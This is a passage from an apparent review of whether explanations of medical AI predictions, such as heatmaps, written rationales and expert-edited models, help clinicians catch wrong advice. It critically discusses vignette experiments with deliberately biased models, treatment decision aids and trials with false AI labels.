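The model's predicted risk dropped sharply after age 100, as if people that old were 30 years younger. The physician had no good evidence that they were at lower risk and feared that they would miss out on care, so the group raised their predicted risk to that of slightly younger patients. Accuracy fell by 0.0004. The tool also showed that the edit affected 28 patients in the sample, disproportionately women, and changed two correct predictions of survival into incorrect predictions of death.

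The size of the accuracy loss does not show whether an edit was right. The test data come from the same hospitals as the training data, where patients with asthma received extra care, so a model that correctly treats asthma as dangerous would look less accurate on them. To judge the edit, one would need to know what happens to these patients without that care.

Edits also depend on values. In a model of sepsis in children, the physician flattened a dip in predicted risk at temperatures of 103 to 104°F and kept the high risk scores for some readings that were probably measurement errors. The physician wanted to avoid missing a sick child, even if that meant more false alarms. Wang and colleagues note that they might edit a prostate cancer model in the opposite direction, because false alarms do more harm there.

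Seven data scientists who tried the tool on a loan model disagreed about what to change. Five thought that one surprising part of a curve made sense, but two of those five flattened it anyway, for different reasons. Wang and colleagues warn that the tool's safeguards, such as a record of every edit, cannot prevent users from adding harmful bias or manipulating predictions. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) uses similar editing outside medicine, adjusting the curves of a model that predicts how ground moves sideways in earthquakes.

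### When experts agree

All these methods assume that the expert is right, and developers often treat agreement among several experts as evidence of that. Agreement protects well against independent mistakes. If three experts each misjudge 20% of items independently, a majority vote is wrong only 10.4% of the time. But if all three make the same mistakes because they learned the same false rule, the vote is still wrong 20% of the time. For example, three psychiatrists who seldom see Parkinson's disease might all approve "still face" as a reason for the man's depression score.

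De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, used agreement among experts to change training data. Their model for a child maltreatment hotline learns from call workers' past decisions where the workers seem to have been consistent, and from recorded outcomes in other cases. The recorded outcome was whether the authorities removed the child from home. This misses children who were at risk but could safely stay with their families. Expert decisions can supply some of the information this proxy label leaves out.

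De-Arteaga and colleagues state that their method assumes consistent decisions are correct, although consistency may also come from shared false beliefs or biases. The observed data cannot distinguish between these explanations without a further assumption about what the experts were trying to achieve, partly because expert decisions determine which outcomes are recorded. If call workers always dismiss a certain kind of call, nobody visits those families, and no record contradicts the workers. The method uses expert agreement to fill such gaps in the records, but a shared mistake could also last longest there.

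Some researchers use expert agreement to choose a model. For instance, Bobes-Bascarán and colleagues wanted a pancreatic cancer model that performed well and whose explanations matched medical opinion. Choosing a different model is safer than rewriting the explanations, because a different model can actually rely on different features. But this approach still favours models whose explanations match current medicine, even when current medicine is wrong.

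In *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification* (2026), Maliagkani, Georgalas and colleagues asked 21 ophthalmologists to rate, from 0 to 4, how well the highlighted areas of retinal scans fitted an AI model's diagnosis. The researchers' own method, TRAST, averaged 2.49, compared with 1.67 for Grad-CAM++ and 1.41 for a hybrid method. The ophthalmologists did not know that one of the methods was new.

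TRAST compares the model's internal description of each small patch with its description of the whole scan, and highlights the patches that differ most. The calculation does not use the diagnosis, so the heatmap would be identical if the model's final step had produced a different diagnosis from the same descriptions. Retinal disease often looks different from the tissue around it, so a map of unusual patches will tend to satisfy an ophthalmologist whatever diagnosis the model produced.

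Maliagkani and colleagues state that their ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness. Such ratings can show which heatmaps doctors find readable and which distract them with highlights outside the retina. They can also reveal a fault in the model, but only if computer tests have already shown that the heatmap method is faithful to the model. Otherwise, a low rating may just mean that the method is poor.

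Maliagkani and colleagues recommend that future studies of weaker models rate heatmaps separately for correct and incorrect diagnoses. Their model was right on 91.8% of 306 scans from another clinic and wrong on about 25. If ophthalmologists found the heatmaps for those incorrectly diagnosed scans as convincing as the rest, a convincing heatmap would not help them spot a wrong diagnosis.

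## Experiments on diagnosis with faulty AI advice

Researchers can test directly whether an explanation helps a doctor spot a wrong diagnosis. They give professionals cases with known answers, attach AI predictions that are sometimes wrong, show an explanation to some participants but not to others, and count the correct decisions. Most of these experiments are vignette studies, in which professionals judge written or simulated cases instead of real patients, so the wrong advice harms nobody.

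### Why wrong advice needs its own count

Researchers have to report results separately for right and wrong advice, because an overall average can hide the effect of an explanation. Suppose an AI tool gives clinicians yes-or-no diagnoses, and they accept 70% of the correct diagnoses and 70% of the incorrect ones. Adding an explanation makes the tool more persuasive, and they now accept 80% of each. Their accuracy rises from 70% to 80% when the tool is right, but falls from 30% to 20% when it is wrong.

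If the tool is right in 80% of cases, adding the explanation raises overall accuracy from 62% to 68%, so it appears to help. If the tool is right in only 40% of cases, accuracy falls from 46% to 44%. Either way, the clinicians are no better at telling good advice from bad with the explanation than without it. A useful explanation would lead them to accept more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice.

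A questionnaire about trust cannot detect this, because a clinician misled by an explanation will probably call it clear and convincing. Yet researchers ask about trust far more often than they test for errors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* reviews 51 studies, found by a search up to November 2025, in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Thirty-three measured trust directly, and 24 of these found that explanations increased it. Only six directly tested whether explanations protected clinicians from wrong predictions. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed 86% of the deliberately wrong predictions.

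The review also counts 23 of 34 studies as showing better decisions, but some of that improvement came from the AI's prediction rather than its explanation. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans three times. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction plus a SmoothGrad heatmap, which averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the scan. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, so the study gives little reason to think the heatmap helped. The review nevertheless lists the full rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among its positive results.

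Most of the 51 studies were small, with a median of ten clinicians. The reviewers judged only eight studies to be at low risk of bias, and they automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk. They had already excluded 90 studies because no health professional had evaluated the explanations.

Reviews of particular diseases found similar gaps. Barki, Chouchen and colleagues (2026), in *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics*, cite a review of 69 cancer studies, of which 83% did not involve clinicians and 87% did not assess the explanations rigorously. For kidney disease, Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026), in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, found that only 16 of 169 studies of AI models used an explanation method and that none of the 169 had a low overall risk of bias.

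### Three planted biases

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an experiment in *JAMA* that tested whether heatmaps would help clinicians notice a biased model. The US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The experiment ran from April 2022 to January 2023 with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

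Each clinician read up to nine vignettes about patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinician judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting disease that narrows the airways) was to have caused the respiratory failure. A patient could have more than one of these conditions.

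The first two vignettes came without AI advice and set a baseline. Six came with an AI score from 0 to 100 for each diagnosis, and the last came with advice from an imaginary colleague. An ordinary model produced the scores for three of the six AI vignettes, and a deliberately biased model produced them for the other three. The clinicians did not know which was which. The trial's registration, reproduced on the website Syfrah, describes three biases, of which each clinician encountered one:

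- Pneumonia was always likely if the patient was 80 or older.
- Heart failure was always likely if the patient had a body mass index of 30 or more.
- COPD was always likely if the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray.

About half of the clinicians also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap on the X-ray whenever a score was above 50. Without AI advice, the clinicians made 73.0% of diagnostic judgements correctly. The table shows how AI advice changed this figure.

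| Advice | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Ordinary model with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased models, the heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the lost accuracy (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the experiment does not rule out a modest benefit. But even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about four points less accurate than they were without AI.

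The Hospitalist, a trade publication, reported that most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have. This would be expected if the clinicians followed the advice, because all three biases made the models predict a disease too often.

The heatmaps made the fault fairly obvious. For the age bias, the researchers trained a model to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. On one X-ray, the heatmap highlighted the bones, whose density changes with age, rather than the lungs. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly.

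This result is harder to explain away than a failure with an unreliable heatmap would be, because the model did rely on the wrong part of the image, the heatmap showed this, and anyone trained to read a chest X-ray could see that the highlighted area was bone rather than lung. Clinicians probably don't simply ignore explanations, since the doctors in the insulin study by He and colleagues reacted to shuffled ones. Jabbour thinks a clinician has to understand what an explanation is communicating as well as the explanation itself. Someone who does not know that models can learn shortcuts may see a bright patch over the spine as a software quirk.

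### Hiding the wrong predictions

If clinicians cannot spot wrong predictions, a hospital might try to hide them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians in nine states, again using cases of respiratory failure. Each clinician judged three cases unaided and then six with AI. One group saw every prediction, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones.

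The researchers analysed only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was wrong and a small share for which they hid a correct prediction to imitate an imperfect filter.

| | Unaided | Wrong prediction shown | Wrong prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

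In the first two columns, wrong advice again lowered performance by more than ten points, which repeats the main finding of 2023 with new participants. Hiding the advice stopped the unnecessary treatment but not the missed treatment. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing score as a sign that the condition was absent, although all of them had ticked a box to confirm that it did not mean this. Alternatively, the diagnoses with a score may have come to mind more easily. Missed treatment increased by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference.

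The filter in this experiment worked because the researchers knew the diagnoses. A filter in clinical use would have to identify wrong predictions without knowing the diagnoses, and would probably miss some. In respiratory failure, missed treatment may do more harm than unnecessary treatment, so a hospital could make fewer errors overall and still put patients at greater risk.

### Skin photographs judged by lay people and doctors

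Readers have to work out what a highlighted area on a heatmap means, whereas a written explanation gives the meaning. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared heatmaps with written explanations in two experiments. In the first, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. In the second, 153 primary care doctors entered up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, which covered a much wider range of skin diseases. The AI was right about 79% of these photographs on average.

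Each participant saw one of four kinds of advice. The basic version gave the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. The others each added a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a 2023 language model that can analyse images. The table shows how the advice changed the accuracy of the lay participants, who were right 69.7% of the time without advice.

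| Advice | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations misled people the most but had the best overall result, because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If the effects in the table stayed the same, written explanations would lead to worse results than the diagnosis alone once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%.

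A separate classifier made each diagnosis, and GPT-4V then wrote an explanation to support it. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but benign mole for a melanoma, and the explanation pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely invented signs, but often cited criteria that were only partly met or hard to see. When the AI was right, lay people also relied more on written explanations that three dermatologists had judged poor than on heatmaps or sets of similar photographs that the dermatologists had judged poor.

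AI advice raised the share of cases in which the doctors' first diagnosis was correct from 11.5% to 33.0%. The basic version added the most, about 26 percentage points, and the written explanation added the least, about 18, but the difference was not significant. Wrong advice barely changed the doctors' accuracy with any kind of explanation. Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors relied on their training and resisted the errors.

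The data don't fully support that conclusion. The doctors were right only 11.5% of the time without help, so they had little accuracy to lose. A doctor who switches from one wrong diagnosis to a different wrong one suggested by the AI scores the same as before. The lay participants started at almost 70% on a question with two possible answers, and their score fell every time they wrongly switched to the AI's answer.

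Xu and colleagues tried to allow for the difficulty of the task by also giving it to 320 medical students. More of the students than of the doctors were "deferential", meaning that they gave correct answers only when the AI was correct. But a participant could fit this label without following the AI. If a doctor ignores the AI completely, has an 11.5% chance of being right about any photograph, and sees two with wrong advice, there is a 78% chance (0.885 × 0.885) that the doctor will get both wrong and count as deferential. The measure therefore does not distinguish a lack of skill from obedience. This also makes it unsurprising that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice, which Xu and colleagues present as a sign that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead.

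The written explanations did make the doctors' confidence match their accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 when they had no AI. This could matter in practice even without a gain in accuracy, because a doctor who knows when to be unsure can ask for a second opinion.

The experiments are also relevant to prejudice, because participants were more accurate on light skin than on dark skin. After AI advice, the gap shrank from 3.3 to 1.7 points among lay people and from 4.6 to 2.9 among doctors. The team had trained the melanoma model to perform about equally well on both skin tones. Xu and colleagues contrast this narrowing with an earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues, in which an AI tool with 47% accuracy widened the gap among primary care doctors.

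### Advice before or after one's own judgement

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the advice. Some gave their own diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. Others saw the AI's diagnosis first, answered, and then reconsidered with the advice hidden. Seeing the AI's diagnosis first may cause anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one encounters.

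The paper's abstract reports that seeing the AI's advice first led to worse outcomes for both lay people and doctors when the AI was wrong, and its discussion calls this clear evidence that clinicians should make a diagnosis before seeing the advice. The detailed results support this less strongly. Final accuracy did not differ between the two orders for either group. The share of deferential participants was 8.4 percentage points higher among lay people who saw the advice first, but the difference was not significant after adjustment for other factors. Among doctors, the largest increase was 19 points, for those who received written explanations. Both figures depend on the flawed measure of deference.

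Asking clinicians to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's advice still has a practical benefit. It records what they thought beforehand, so a hospital could count how often the tool turned a right answer into a wrong one. Heatmaps and questionnaires don't provide that information. However, this step takes extra time for every patient, including the majority for whom the tool and the clinician agree.

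### Written explanations and heatmaps on X-rays

The skin experiments could not show how far written explanations mislead medically trained people, because the doctors' accuracy was already so low. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested this better with chest X-rays. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. For each of 80 X-rays, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and it was wrong 30% of the time. Participants judged 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The researchers told them that each format came from a different AI, although the same model made all the predictions.

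On average, participants ranked the written explanations first and the heatmaps last, behind no explanation. They also believed that the AI with heatmaps was less accurate than the AI with written explanations. But when the advice was wrong, participants were least accurate with written explanations, scoring 6.2 percentage points lower than with heatmaps and 7.3 points lower than with both together. Across all the X-rays, including those with correct advice, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four formats.

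Three radiologists had separately rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. An explanation can accurately describe a shadow in the lung and still accompany the wrong diagnosis. This combination was particularly misleading. When the AI was wrong but the written explanation was mostly correct, participants were about 10% more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on antidepressant choice in which explanations of wrong predictions caused similar harm.

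In the opposite case, where right advice came with good explanations and wrong advice with poor ones, showing both text and a heatmap raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. Kayser and colleagues therefore see promise in combining text and heatmaps. However, a clinic cannot ensure that explanations are good only when the advice is right, because it would have to know the diagnosis already.

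### Ten readers, ten reactions

To study how much individual readers differ, Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and a junior obstetric doctor to estimate the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images. They worked first alone, then with the AI's estimate, and finally with an added explanation that compared parts of the image with parts of earlier ones. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation. As in the neurosurgeon study, most of the improvement came from the prediction, and the further improvement with the explanation was not statistically significant.

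To measure how strongly the AI influenced each estimate, the researchers used the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate}-\text{first estimate}}$$

A value of 0 means the participant ignored the AI, and 1 means the participant adopted its estimate. The average was 0.65 without explanations, so someone who first estimated 200 days and saw an AI estimate of 220 would typically move to 213. With explanations it was 0.71, not a significant change.

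Individual participants differed widely from these averages. One agreed with the AI on 49% of images before seeing explanations and on 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Some became less accurate with explanations. Age, experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit, though ten people are too few to rule out such a link. Participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to be those who had improved. This is more encouraging than the result of the X-ray study, but a hospital would learn who had been helped only after the tool was in use.

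### Checking the answer instead of the reasoning

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations so often disappoint because they improve a decision only to the extent that they let the reader verify the answer. In their main example, an AI states that there is a way through a maze and draws the route. Finding a route could take a long search, but the reader can quickly check one by following the line to see whether it crosses a wall.

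Most explanations in medicine list what influenced the model, and the reader still has to work out the diagnosis. According to Fok and Weld, such lists seldom expose errors because a model can give a credible reason for a wrong answer. They add that a reader who rejects a reason that looks wrong learns little about the answer, which may still be right, and must work out the diagnosis from the beginning.

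They judge success by complementary performance, which means that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. If the AI is right with probability *a*, the person is right with probability *h*, their errors are independent, and the person can always tell whether the AI's answer is correct, their joint accuracy is

$$a+(1-a)\,h$$

If the lay people who judged moles had accepted the AI's answer whenever it was right and otherwise solved the problem alone, their accuracy would have been about 95% (0.833 + 0.167 × 0.697). They reached 75.8%, which is lower than the AI's own 83.3%. The other experiments that report accuracy for people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI had the same outcome.

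| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moles, lay people (Xu and colleagues) | 69.7% correct | 83.3% correct | 75.8% correct |
| Skin diseases, doctors (Xu and colleagues) | 11.5% correct | about 79% correct | 33.0% correct |
| Fetal age (Nicolson and colleagues) | 23.5 days' error | 9.4 days' error | 14.3 days' error |

In all three tasks, people would have done better by copying the AI every time. The doctors in particular often did not rank the AI's diagnosis first even when it was correct, so excessive trust was not their main problem. A reviewer who overrules good advice also harms patients, and an experiment would miss this harm if it counted only the wrong advice that people accepted.

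Fok and Weld support their account with a table of 29 experiments. In the five where explanations allowed verification, people and AI together outperformed either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they did so even without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, and only one of the 29 experiments was medical. A stricter test would have independent judges rate how verifiable each explanation is before anyone collects the data.

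The later experiments mostly fit the account. A heatmap of a chest X-ray cannot show whether the patient has pneumonia, so one would not expect it to help much. The *JAMA* result is even more discouraging than Fok and Weld's argument. They say a highlight outside the lung should raise concern, but clinicians in the *JAMA* experiment saw highlights much like that and their accuracy hardly recovered.

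In the X-ray study, participants could check whether the shadow described in a written explanation was there. Sometimes it was, but the diagnosis was still wrong. As with the 67-year-old man's slow speech, confirming a sign does not confirm its cause, but a clinician may feel more certain of the diagnosis after doing so.

Fok and Weld's account also suggests a better design. They describe a second puzzle, in which the AI says which of three exits is nearest. Drawing only the route to that exit does not help much, because the reader cannot compare it with the others. Drawing the shortest route to each exit would show which is nearest. The similar photographs in the skin experiment had the same limitation as the single route, because all of them had the diagnosis that the AI had chosen. Showing the most similar melanomas next to the most similar harmless moles would let the reader compare them.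 The review of 51 studies provides some support for this idea. Of the two studies that found explanations protected clinicians from errors, one presented contrasting arguments and the other deliberately made the advice harder to accept without thinking.

Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision. If an explanation leads a doctor to a fracture that is plainly visible on the X-ray, it does not matter whether the model found the fracture the same way. Faithfulness matters when someone wants to repair the model or judge how it will perform at another hospital.

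### What vignettes leave out

Researchers cannot ethically give wrong advice about real patients, so they often have to use vignettes for these experiments. Vignettes also provide a reference answer for every case, though that answer can be debatable. In the study of hidden predictions, the reference answers came from several doctors who reviewed the patients' records afterwards.

Some features of vignettes probably make clinicians look worse than they are. The doctors in the skin experiment saw only a photograph and had no medical history or chance to examine the patient. Clinicians can often best catch a wrong prediction by using information that the model never had, and most vignettes leave that information out. The participants also had less at stake than in real practice. Jabbour and colleagues told clinicians that their nine cases would take about 20 minutes and paid them with a 50-dollar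 gift card. The researchers acknowledge that people might rely on AI differently under the pressure of real practice.

Other features of these experiments could make clinicians look better than they would in practice. In the *JAMA* experiment, half of the AI-assisted vignettes used a biased model. A commercial product should be wrong less often, and people who rarely see an error may stop looking for one. None of the experiments followed clinicians long enough to test how their checking changes with experience. Over several months, a doctor might learn that a tool overdiagnoses pneumonia in old people, or might stop opening the heatmaps.

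Some researchers have tested AI advice in more realistic conditions. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a simulated intensive care unit where doctors examined a mannequin, reviewed patient data and received both safe and unsafe AI recommendations, while an experimenter played the bedside nurse. Of the eight studies that the imaging review rated at low risk of bias, only one tested a tool in real time with patients. In that study, emergency doctors received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps and did not change their diagnoses. Clinicians in a busy department may be less likely to follow bad advice than the vignettes suggest, but they may also ignore good advice.

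## Experiments on treatment choice and learning from outcomes

Researchers can count mistakes on diagnostic vignettes because each has a reference answer, but a treatment choice often has none. *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency* (Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented patient with depression who has a 46% chance of remission (few or no remaining symptoms) and a 25% risk of sexual side effects on sertraline, compared with 39% and 5% on bupropion. Even if these predictions are right, the better drug depends on how much she minds the side effects.

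Waiting for the outcome only partly helps a doctor judge a treatment choice. An antidepressant may take 4 to 12 weeks to show an effect, according to *AI-assisted prediction of differential response to antidepressant classes using electronic health records*, and people vary widely in how they respond. If a patient recovers on sertraline, her doctor still does not know whether she would have recovered on bupropion or without any drug.

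### Antidepressant recommendations, right and wrong

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) describes an early experiment that used specialists' opinions in place of a known answer. In August 2019, 220 US clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for five invented patients. Each patient had already tried one drug without success and had a medical condition that counted against certain others. Five experienced specialists in psychiatric drugs had scored 24 antidepressants for each patient as 0 (worst choice), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best). A clinician's accuracy was the average score of the drugs the clinician chose.

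Each clinician judged five cases unaided and 12 with a recommendation. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made eight right and four wrong. They described each one as coming from a different model, so that nobody would form a view of how reliable "the AI" was. The recommendations came with one of four kinds of explanation:

- no explanation
- a placebo, which said only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes
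- four features of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction
- prescribing rules relevant to the patient, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia

Without advice, the clinicians scored 0.357. The table shows their scores with it.

| Explanation | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
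| Patient features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Right recommendations did not significantly improve accuracy, while wrong ones lowered it to 0.299 on average. Accuracy fell most when the wrong drug came with a list of patient features, the only explanation for which the drop was significant by itself. The differences between the explanations were not significant, so the experiment does not show that listing features is worse than giving no reason. It also provides no evidence that any of the explanations protected clinicians from a wrong recommendation.

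At least one of the errors was visible in the case file. The vignette mentioned that the patient had hypertensive heart disease, and the wrong recommendation was venlafaxine, which is a poorer choice for such patients according to guidelines.

Clinicians who knew machine learning well followed the recommendations 5% of the time, while those who did not know it at all followed them 34% of the time. The first group was also more confident and slightly less accurate. Two thirds of the recommendations were right, so copying every one would have scored 0.667, and ignoring nearly all of them was a poor way of checking them.

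These scores measure agreement with five specialists, all from the north-eastern United States. The low unaided score could mean that many psychiatrists choose badly, or that the specialists shared preferences that other psychiatrists reasonably reject. Only patient outcomes could show which is true.

### What later studies measured

Psychiatrists can recognise bad treatment advice when their task is to rate it. Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023), in *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, showed 83 psychiatrists and trainees the notes of an invented patient with depression. Recommendations that contradicted guidelines, such as reducing a drug on which she was improving, received an average rating of 1.80 out of 5, and sound ones received 3.37. Telling participants that a sound recommendation came from AI instead of her psychiatrist lowered its rating from 3.61 to 3.13. But the participants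 did not choose a treatment. The clinicians in Jacobs and colleagues' study also rated wrong recommendations slightly less helpful than right ones, but still chose worse drugs after seeing the wrong ones.

Other researchers avoid the need for a right answer by measuring how far advice changes a decision. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to set doses for patients with sepsis, for which there is no agreed best dose. When doctors saw an AI suggestion, their fluid doses differed from those of unadvised doctors by an average of 90 ml an hour. When they also saw which features had influenced the suggestion, the average difference was 85 ml an hour, so the explanation added no influence. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were were unrelated to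 how closely they followed the explained advice.

In data from 2022, Kleinerman and colleagues recorded the antidepressants that 22 physicians chose before and after using a decision aid. One version displayed only the probabilities of remission and side effects. Another ranked the drugs using weights set by three senior psychiatrists, and a third let the physician set the weights with sliders. The physicians changed their choice in five of 19 cases with the first version, three of 19 with the second and six of 18 with the third. They rated the sliders most useful, and the researchers suggest that adjustable weights can support more informed decisions. But the sliders led to only one more changed choice than the first version and three more than the second, which is too few to show that decisions were more informed, and a changed choice is not necessarily a better one. The physicians also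 reported being influenced about twice as often as their recorded choices changed.

Two randomised trials followed real patients. In *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)*, Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues (2025) gave one group of clinicians a tool that combined guideline advice with an AI model's remission probabilities for ten drug treatments. The other group received guideline training and the patients' questionnaire results. At the end of the study, 12 of the 42 patients whose clinicians had the tool were in remission, compared with none of the 19 whose clinicians did not have it.

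The lack of any recoveries in the comparison group exaggerates the difference. Benrimoh and colleagues would have expected about 10% of these patients to recover, and at that rate a group of 19 would have no recoveries about 14% of the time (0.9^19). The trial ended early for lack of money, and many of its authors worked for or owned shares in the company that made the tool. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of the guideline advice. About two thirds of the clinicians opened the AI predictions at the first visit, but almost none did later, when they mostly used the rest of the tool.

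The larger trial tested PETRUSHKA, a tool from the University of Oxford, with 540 people in Brazil, Canada and the UK. According to the trial's ISRCTN registry entry, the patient rates how much various side effects matter, sees a short list of antidepressants with their side effects and predicted benefit, and chooses one. Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues report in *A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder* that 17% of the PETRUSHKA group had stopped their drug by eight weeks, compared with 27% under usual care. At 24 weeks, the PETRUSHKA group's depression scores were about two points lower on a 27-point scale, but fewer than half of the participants supplied a score. Patients and doctors knew who had used the tool.

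The University of Oxford (2026) calls this the first demonstration that a clinical prediction tool for mental health is effective. The trial gives good reason to think that the whole procedure helps people stay on treatment. It does not show that the individual predictions were right, since patients might have stayed on treatment longer simply because they avoided the side effects they most disliked. Neither trial included deliberately wrong recommendations, so neither shows whether a clinician would have noticed one.

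### Sixty patients and a false label

A doctor who cannot judge a prediction in advance might still find out it is wrong from what happens to patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) describes two online experiments that tested this with 223 doctors in all. The doctors imagined treating a rare disease with a new drug of unproven benefit. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as "lowly sensitive". For each patient, the doctor saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

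The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered if they received the drug and 20% if they did not, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. After the last patient, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective). Vinas and colleagues define the correct rating as the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it, in percentage points.

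| | "Highly sensitive" | "Lowly sensitive" | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 0.89 | 0.56 | |
| Experiment 1: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 0.78 | 0.37 | |
| Experiment 2: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The doctors gave the drug more often to "highly sensitive" patients and thought it worked better for them. After seeing 60 patients whose recoveries did not fit the labels, the doctors in the first experiment still rated the labelling's reliability 3.65 out of 5. Their attitudes to AI did not predict how often they treated either group.

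These experiments test whether doctors learn from outcomes. Because the labels came without explanations, the results do not show whether a stated reason would have made the doctors more or less sceptical. The experiments also lacked a group without labels and a group with labels from a human source. The same researchers had found a similar pattern among people who were not doctors, using labels that the researchers did not attribute to AI, so the problem is probably not specific to AI.

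### How equal effects come to look unequal

Multiplying the average treatment rates by the recovery rates gives the results that a typical doctor would have seen.

| | Treated | Treated and recovered | Untreated | Untreated and recovered | All recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, "highly sensitive" | 26.8 | 18.8 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 19.4 of 30 |
| Experiment 1, "lowly sensitive" | 16.7 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 2.7 | 14.4 of 30 |
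| Experiment 2, "highly sensitive" | 23.5 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 21 of 30 |
| Experiment 2, "lowly sensitive" | 11.0 | 7.7 | 19.0 | 13.3 | 21 of 30 |

In the first experiment, about five more patients recovered in the "highly sensitive" group than in the "lowly sensitive" group because doctors treated more of that group. A doctor who remembered only the recoveries would think the AI had been right. The false label also harmed the "lowly sensitive" patients, five more of whom would have recovered if doctors had treated them as often as the others. If such a label were correlated with age or ethnicity, doctors could withhold an effective drug from a group of people and then take their poor recovery as proof that the drug does not work for them.

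Total recoveries cannot explain the second experiment, because they were equal. The groups differed in how often the drug and a recovery occurred together, about 16 times in one group and eight in the other. People tend to give these coincidences the most weight when they judge causes, according to research reviewed by Yarritu and Matute (2015), in *Previous knowledge can induce an illusion of causality through actively biasing behavior*. The correct calculation uses all four possible results:

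$$\Delta p=\frac{a}{a+b}-\frac{c}{c+d}$$

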